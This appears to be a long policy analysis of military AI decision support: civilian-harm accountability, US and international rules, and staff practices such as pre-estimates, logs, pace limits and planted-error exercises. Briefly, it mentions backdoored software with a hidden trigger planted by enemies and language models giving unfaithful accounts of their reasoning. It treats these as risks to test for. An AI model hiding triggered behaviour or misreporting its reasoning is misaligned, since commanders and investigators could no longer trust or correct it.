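Elish's claim is also incomplete as a prediction about armed forces, because they do not always blame an operator. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. That would make it less likely that nobody is held responsible, but it could also make the named person the crumple zone in advance, unless that person can examine the advice and reject it.

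### When no one can say whether AI was used

All these judgements depend on knowing what was on the screen. To defend the commander, a lawyer needs to show that the estimate was three. To assess the analyst, an investigator needs to know when the aid agency's message arrived and who opened it. Without records, nobody can establish what information was available, so the Rendulic rule becomes very hard to apply, and a guilty officer could be cleared or an innocent one blamed.

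In March 2026 several accounts of an American strike in Iraq suggested that such records might not exist. On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". BNN Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that American forces had hit targets identified by AI. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reported that algorithms had helped narrow down that night's targets.

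One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), written with The Independent, reports Central Command's answers when reporters asked whether AI had contributed to his death. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

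The statement is real but narrower than some summaries imply. It concerned a single strike and did not deny that AI had helped with others that night. Airwars treats the two answers as contradictory. They can both be true if the investigators found no sign of AI because they never looked, but that would be no more reassuring. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they cover whether civilians were harmed, not what technology helped choose the target.

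According to an earlier Airwars case file, the military's published report did not say whether the deaths it admitted occurred in Iraq or Syria. Most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him as a militia "martyr".

Recording the use of AI is not technically difficult. Airwars notes that the US agency that analyses satellite imagery uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated products. If that disclosure stayed attached to a target from the first image to the order to strike, an investigator could answer the question about al-Rawi in minutes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require logs for a similar purpose.

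### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had planned a better system for recording civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

The department was making progress until early 2025. It had hired specialists, rewritten doctrine and set up a centre for protecting civilians. The main text of the review lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete by February 2025, though an appendix lists six and five. That month a senior Pentagon official and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed cutting or closing the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials had already stopped funding parts of the programme, and many of the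 specialists had left or changed jobs.

The Army also stopped paying for a data platform due to open on 1 October 2025. The platform would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format, and the centre needed it for three of the nine purposes Congress had set for the centre in law. It might not have settled the question about al-Rawi, since a standard report of a death need not mention the software behind the strike. But it would have made it much easier to compare strikes and notice, for instance, that 20 bad estimates all came from old population data.

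Another unfinished task, which affects predictions more directly, is to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staffs use for levels of certainty. The plan gave this task to the Joint Staff. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent, a finding the Joint Staff disputed. If "likely" means 55 per cent to an analyst and 90 per cent to a commander, an inquiry may find that both acted reasonably on the same sentence but understood the risk differently.

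The review says the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, but it does not establish that the department broke the law. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the centre still had full-time staff and therefore met its legal obligation, and declined to draw up the compliance plan the inspector general wanted. Both of the review's recommendations were unresolved when it appeared. Just Security goes further than the review and says it reveals violations of both policy and law, while also noting doubts about the inspector general's political independence.

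Congress could use the review immediately. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. This political accountability did not require proof of who had known what before a particular strike, but it also brought no remedy to any particular family.

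Missing records can weaken even that kind of accountability. The Intercept (2026) reported that the top American commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties in the same week, saying that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The defunded platform could have helped corroborate them. By August, Rose and Allam (2026) were reporting in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

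Meanwhile, the centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, according to a July report in The Intercept. If the assistant wrongly concludes that a strike killed nobody, investigators may never open a case, and so may never discover that the original estimate was wrong.

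## Third view: rules and working practices can keep judgement meaningful

Supporters of the third view accept a point from each of the others. A commander has the authority to refuse a model's advice, but software can still leave that commander with little of substance to decide. They argue that which of these matters more depends on how a headquarters organises its work.

Suppose two battalions have the same simulation, the same mission and the same ten hours. The first commander sees "1. Forest" on a slide five minutes before the order has to go out. The second commander set a limit on losses before the first run, the staff wrote down their own estimates, and the slide lists the conditions under which Road would be better. Both commanders may choose Forest, but only the second has a reasonable chance of noticing if it is a mistake.

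Armies can test this argument by checking whether staffs catch more errors under better rules and working practices. Critics doubt that the current ones achieve much. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, write that current oversight "nominally" puts a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and the opacity of the software undermine this oversight. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) likewise questions whether it is enough for a human to authorise each attack, so adding another approval step would not address these criticisms.

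### The American rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

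Any part of the department that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must also submit it for senior review, unless an exemption applies. The directive did not require a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving out the CIA and wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

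The directive does not cover most decision-support systems because its definitions depend on what a weapon does. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A program that ranks Road and Forest does not engage targets, so neither definition fits it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that the directive does not extend to software that ranks courses of action, but Just Security calls it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall.

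The directive may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. That period ended around September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a person now initiates each action, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI outputs without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always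 in the loop for critical operational decisions. For the battalion, that would guarantee that a person approves the decision, but not that anyone examines the simulation's assumptions first.

### International commitments

The most relevant international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support, but is not legally binding.

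The UN talks in Geneva have concentrated on weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), the draft by the talks' expert group, the GGE on LAWS, says that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Such measures would be very useful to a battalion staff, but the draft covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Its December wording was also provisional, so it is not a safe guide to what states agreed. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and days later Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

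Governments remained far apart at the same meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

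Even a strong treaty might not have helped the battalion. The ICRC (2026) wanted a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Neither rule would affect a forecast of vehicle losses.

In 2025, 156 states supported a General Assembly resolution that urged the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty. Other General Assembly resolutions concern military AI more broadly, and states held exchanges on it in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued then that decision support can weaken the judgement the law depends on, and that states may come to accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessment.

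At the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China did not.

| | Legally binding? | Covers decision support? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon internally | Not software that only advises |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes, as part of military AI |
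| UN expert group's elements (2026) | No | No, only autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (2025) | No | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM principles (2026) | No | Yes, in general terms |

No instrument in the table both binds a commander and covers a simulation that compares plans. The general law of war binds the commander but has no rules on how a staff should present a forecast.

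### Proposals to fill the gap

In a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. They also want lawyers to examine the software as a "means or method of warfare", the category that triggers a legal review of a new weapon.

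Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of staff time. If ten people would need about two long days to quickly check the first day's targets in the Iran war once, they would need about eight to check them at four stages. A headquarters could reserve the full review for targets with old or conflicting data, but it would then depend on whatever sorted the targets to identify them.

Their wording also leaves a gap, because the rule on accountability applies to AI that generates targets or recommends lethal force. A ranking of two routes arguably does neither, although choosing Forest sends soldiers into a fight. If the Pentagon adopted the wording as it stands, the rule might not cover the battalion's simulation, even though its forecast could determine who dies.

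The memo's other proposals deal with the software and its users. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want:

- more testing now, before a Pentagon team finishes the standard assessment framework that Congress has ordered
- trials in simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure and when a crisis could escalate
- protection against enemies who corrupt training data, feed in false sensor readings or plant hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger
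- purchasing standards that require suppliers to provide readable records of a system's reasoning and to declare where it can't be interpreted
- training for operators, commanders and the technicians who maintain the systems.

A language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that omits what produced the answer, which is why the memo calls for records that are "faithful" as well as readable. A conventional combat simulation doesn't reason in words, so its equivalent would be a list of the inputs, the software version and the random numbers used, so that an analyst could repeat the run exactly.

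The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and disregard it without halting the operation. It urges more caution with tools that predict or recommend than with those that only describe. It also takes seriously Holland Michel's warning that users may be willing to examine an output but unable to because the system is too complex.

Checking the simulation against another source only works if the source is independent. Suppose the simulation misses a flooded track one time in ten and a patrol misses it one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it one time in 50. A second program that reads the same outdated map will miss it whenever the first does, so its agreement adds no evidence that the track is clear.

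Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, would reorganise oversight more thoroughly. He argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allies to agree now which judgements must stay human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. He draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or deprive the troops of their local informants.

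The battalion could divide the work in the same way. One officer would check whether the forecast is sound, and another would ask whether the plan serves the brigade's purpose even if every number is right. This takes an officer's time, and Summers argues for it without a trial to show that it improves decisions. But it would keep officers from ending a discussion about the clinic beside the junction just because they have a tidy loss estimate.

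### Before the simulation's answer appears

The easiest safeguard is to have people write down an estimate before they see the simulation's. The intelligence, operations and logistics officers each record how many vehicles they think Forest would lose, say 7, 10 and 12. When the simulation returns 4, all three estimates are higher, which gives the staff reason to ask what the model left out. If the officers had seen the 4 first, they might well have settled on 5 or 6.

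The flight-planning experiments of the 1990s support this practice, but the West Point survey can't show how much the order matters, because every participant answered before seeing any advice.

The estimates take about five minutes, which the commander could instead spend writing down the weights and limits that the software must use. Officers may also become attached to their first answers and resist a better forecast. To reduce this risk, the commander can ask each officer what evidence would change the estimate, and can treat the software's figure as one more entry on the list. Estimates from people who have never planned such an attack might not be worth collecting.

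A plan that the staff develops without the model protects against a different error. If the road database omits the logging track, no number of runs will produce Forest, but a sergeant who has driven down the track could suggest it. Two officers might work apart from the rest, with a paper map and no access to the software's list. They would then test their plan in the simulation. If the simulation can't represent the plan, the commander learns that it has a gap.

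Only about half of the human planners' options in the third DASH experiment were viable, so a staff short of time might do better to check the machine's best plan than to rely on a single plan made by hand. The handmade plan is most valuable when it differs from the others, so a third version of Road would waste the officers' time. Planning by hand also maintains officers' ability to plan without software. The ICRC wants people to be free to disregard a system's output, but that freedom would mean little if they could not plan without the system.

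### What the briefing should show

A briefing that gives ranges and assumptions lets the commander see what would change the recommendation. For the battalion, three lines would be enough:

- Forest leads if avoiding losses carries more than half the weight.
- Its travel time assumes that the track is dry.
- Nobody has simulated an ambush.

The last line might do the most good, because it tells the commander where to send a patrol.

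People can easily misread a range of simulated results. Suppose the staff runs Forest 19 times and reports losses of three to eight vehicles. Even if the real battle behaved like one more run, it would have a one in ten chance of falling outside that range, since any of the 20 results is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The true chance is greater because the model isn't a perfect copy of the battle. Casualty forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War came with a wide range and were still far too high. A staff should therefore say whether its range covers only chance events within the model or also uncertainty about the model itself.

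More lines on a slide also take longer to read, and a commander given 15 conditions may ignore them all. The staff has to pick the two or three that could reverse the choice, which filters the information again. The staff can keep the rest in an annex that the commander can open.

Accreditation can help staff decide which numbers to put on a briefing slide. An army might approve a simulation for estimating fuel and travel time on dry roads, but not for predicting losses. The software could then print the loss figure in grey with the words "not approved for this use", and display the date of its data. The Norwegian prototype's manual listed its faults, but the one published briefing slide mentioned none of them. A warning attached to the number would have been harder to leave out.

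Approval for each use takes time, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models leaves little room for full trials. One compromise is to keep several hundred old test cases and run every new version on them, with further trials if the answers change much. This would catch a version that has begun to underestimate fuel needs, but it would be less useful for checking loss forecasts, because few combat forecasts have a known right answer. An army that insisted on fully validating loss forecasts might never approve any, so it would have to let commanders use unapproved figures to prompt questions.

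### Logs, training and pace

Records are useful to commanders as well as investigators, because a staff can use them to learn how far to trust a tool. The Pentagon already requires similar records from its programmers. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used. It also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security. A planning log would also record what the commander saw and when, what the commander decided, and what happened afterwards.

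A simple log can expose careless approval. Suppose a staff accepts 196 of 200 fuel and travel forecasts, and exercises later show that 180 were right. The staff rejected only four, so it must have accepted at least 16 of the 20 wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 98 per cent would not be a concern if the forecasts were nearly always right.

Officers may write logs with a future inquiry in mind. If an officer must explain every rejected recommendation in writing but can accept one with a click, the paperwork encourages acceptance. Asking for one sentence of explanation in both cases would remove that incentive, though rushed staff may soon write the same sentence every time.

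Training is the most popular remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the nine-country survey, knowing about AI seemed to help some people choose when to switch, but it did not explain the West Point cadets' advantage over the public. Neither survey tested training itself. A lecture on automation bias alone is unlikely to do much. Practice with a particular simulation, including examples of its failures and immediate feedback, seems more promising because it teaches officers when to distrust that simulation. Officers would need to repeat this practice after major software updates, and it would need to be repeated whenever the staff rotates.

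The ICRC wants users to have time to deliberate. Limiting how many targets each reviewer receives may be more effective than setting a minimum review period, because an officer can spend ten minutes looking at a screen without thinking. If software proposes 30 targets an hour and a proper review takes ten minutes, the headquarters needs five reviewers. With two, it must either let 18 targets an hour pile up or cut each review to four minutes. A cap of 12 an hour would force senior officers to choose between more staff and fewer strikes, instead of leaving two tired reviewers to deal with the excess.

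For the battalion, a limit on pace could mean freezing the ranking during the decision briefing. New drone reports would still arrive, but the software would interrupt only if a report met a condition the commander had set, such as signs of an enemy on the track. This would give the commander 15 minutes to consider a ranking that didn't change. If the condition were badly chosen, though, the software could hold back something important.

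Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second reviews and the late discovery of the false report about a Chinese ship both suggest that time matters. Neither shows how much time is enough, and no published trial seems to have compared staffs with and without a pace limit.

### Planting wrong answers

Armies can test whether these practices work by having the organisers of an exercise alter some of the simulation's outputs and count how many of the errors the staff misses. The organisers might shorten Forest's travel time by two hours, leave a river off the map, or swap the loss figures for two plans.

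Suppose staffs catch all 29 planted errors. If they missed one error in ten on average, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047. That is less than 5 per cent, so the result supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below 10 per cent in the conditions of the exercise. Twenty-eight errors would be too few, because 0.9^28 is about 0.052.

Meeting a stricter standard takes many more trials. The table shows how many planted errors staffs would have to catch, without missing any, to support a given claim.

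| Claim, at 95% confidence | Errors to catch without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |

A score of 28 out of 29 supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 15 per cent. To support the 10 per cent claim with one miss, the organisers would need 46 errors.

With a miss rate just under 10 per cent, the number of errors that reach the commander depends on how often the software is wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and the staff misses a tenth of them, five wrong outputs still reach the commander. That might be acceptable for fuel estimates, but it would be a poor standard for air strikes near a school.

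The organisers also have to count the correct outputs that staffs reject, because a staff that distrusts every output will catch all 29 errors but learn nothing from the simulation. If the organisers mix the errors with 261 correct outputs and a staff rejects every error but also 130 of the correct outputs, its perfect score on the errors reflects algorithm aversion more than judgement.

The calculation assumes that each error is a separate test. In practice, ten staffs might face about three errors each, and a careful staff will probably catch all three while a careless one misses several. If every staff caught either all of its errors or none, the exercise would amount to only ten tests, and a perfect score would support only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 26 per cent. The errors are probably neither fully separate nor fully linked, so spreading them over many staffs is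 better than giving one staff dozens.

People also look harder when they expect errors. If one output in ten is wrong, a staff will soon become suspicious, whereas a real system might run for weeks without an obvious fault. To plant 29 errors at a rate of one in 100, the organisers would need 2,900 outputs. They could realistically collect that many fuel or travel forecasts over a year of exercises, but not that many complete battle plans.

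The errors must also resemble real ones. An ambush that nobody entered into the simulation is harder to notice than a tank crossing a lake. Exercises of this kind will not reveal the hidden behaviour that Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear, because software with a secret trigger would perform normally until the enemy used the trigger. Technical testing has to check for that behaviour instead.

European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a partial precedent. The organisers of a crisis simulation included machine-generated outputs to explore how an apparently intelligent system affected the group's confidence and its view of which information was credible. The exercise was designed for reflection and did not produce a miss rate, but it shows that participants can work with such outputs in a simulated crisis. Organisers who plant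 errors should reveal all of them afterwards, so that no participant leaves believing a false travel time or distrusting a sound program.

The most useful exercise would have half the staffs write their own estimates before seeing the simulation's output, while the other half saw the output immediately. Both groups would face the same planted errors. If they missed about the same number of errors, the army could drop the estimates and save the five minutes.

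### Whether an army can afford the checks

The main objection to these rules and practices is that checks take time, and the enemy may not bother with them. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If one side needs 20 minutes to approve a plan and the other needs 20 seconds, the slower side may lose the battle before its commanders can reach a good decision.

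But most planning has some room for checks. In the second DASH experiment, the software finished its plans almost 16 minutes sooner than the human staff. A staff that used the software and then spent ten minutes on checks would still finish almost six minutes sooner than a staff without it. Some checks take no time at the moment of decision, since an army can accredit software and train officers long beforehand.

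A check is worth its delay if *e* × *c* × *L* is greater than *D*, where *e* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the extra loss from following a wrong recommendation, and *D* is the average loss from the delay. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong, the check catches half of those, and following a wrong recommendation means losing nine extra vehicles. The check then saves an average of 0.45 vehicles, so it is worth making if the average loss from the delay is 0.3 vehicles, but not if it is one.

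A ship's crew with a missile 30 seconds away will often fail this test, and has no time for a ten-minute review. Summers points out that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Commanders can exercise their judgement when they set those limits, by deciding what the system may fire at and when it must be off. This works less well for a battalion attack, because nobody can list beforehand everything that might happen on the logging track.

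A faster enemy makes delay more harmful and so raises *D*, but it doesn't make the battalion's software more accurate. If the forecast is often wrong, a battalion that skips the checks because the enemy does will make the same mistakes sooner.

An enemy commander who never questions the software may also be easier to deceive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that false data and electronic warfare can turn reliance on autonomy into a "targetable vulnerability". Blue might, for instance, park decoy vehicles beside the logging track so that Red's software sends its reserve there, and an unquestioning Red commander would have no reason to look again. This is plausible, though a good decoy could also fool a human scout. The group is an advocacy organisation and gives no measure of how often such deception would work.

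Summers adds that careful oversight helps hold alliances together and keep the support of local people. These benefits build up over months or years, so they do not help a commander who has to take a junction by nightfall. They give governments a reason to pay for more reviewers and better records, but a battalion still has to justify each check by what it saves that day.

Exercises could supply some of the missing numbers. Organisers could plant errors, count how many a check catches, and time the check. The harm done by the delay is harder to measure because it depends on what the enemy does with the extra minutes. People could play the enemy and use that time however they liked, which would at least test the claim that every minute counts.
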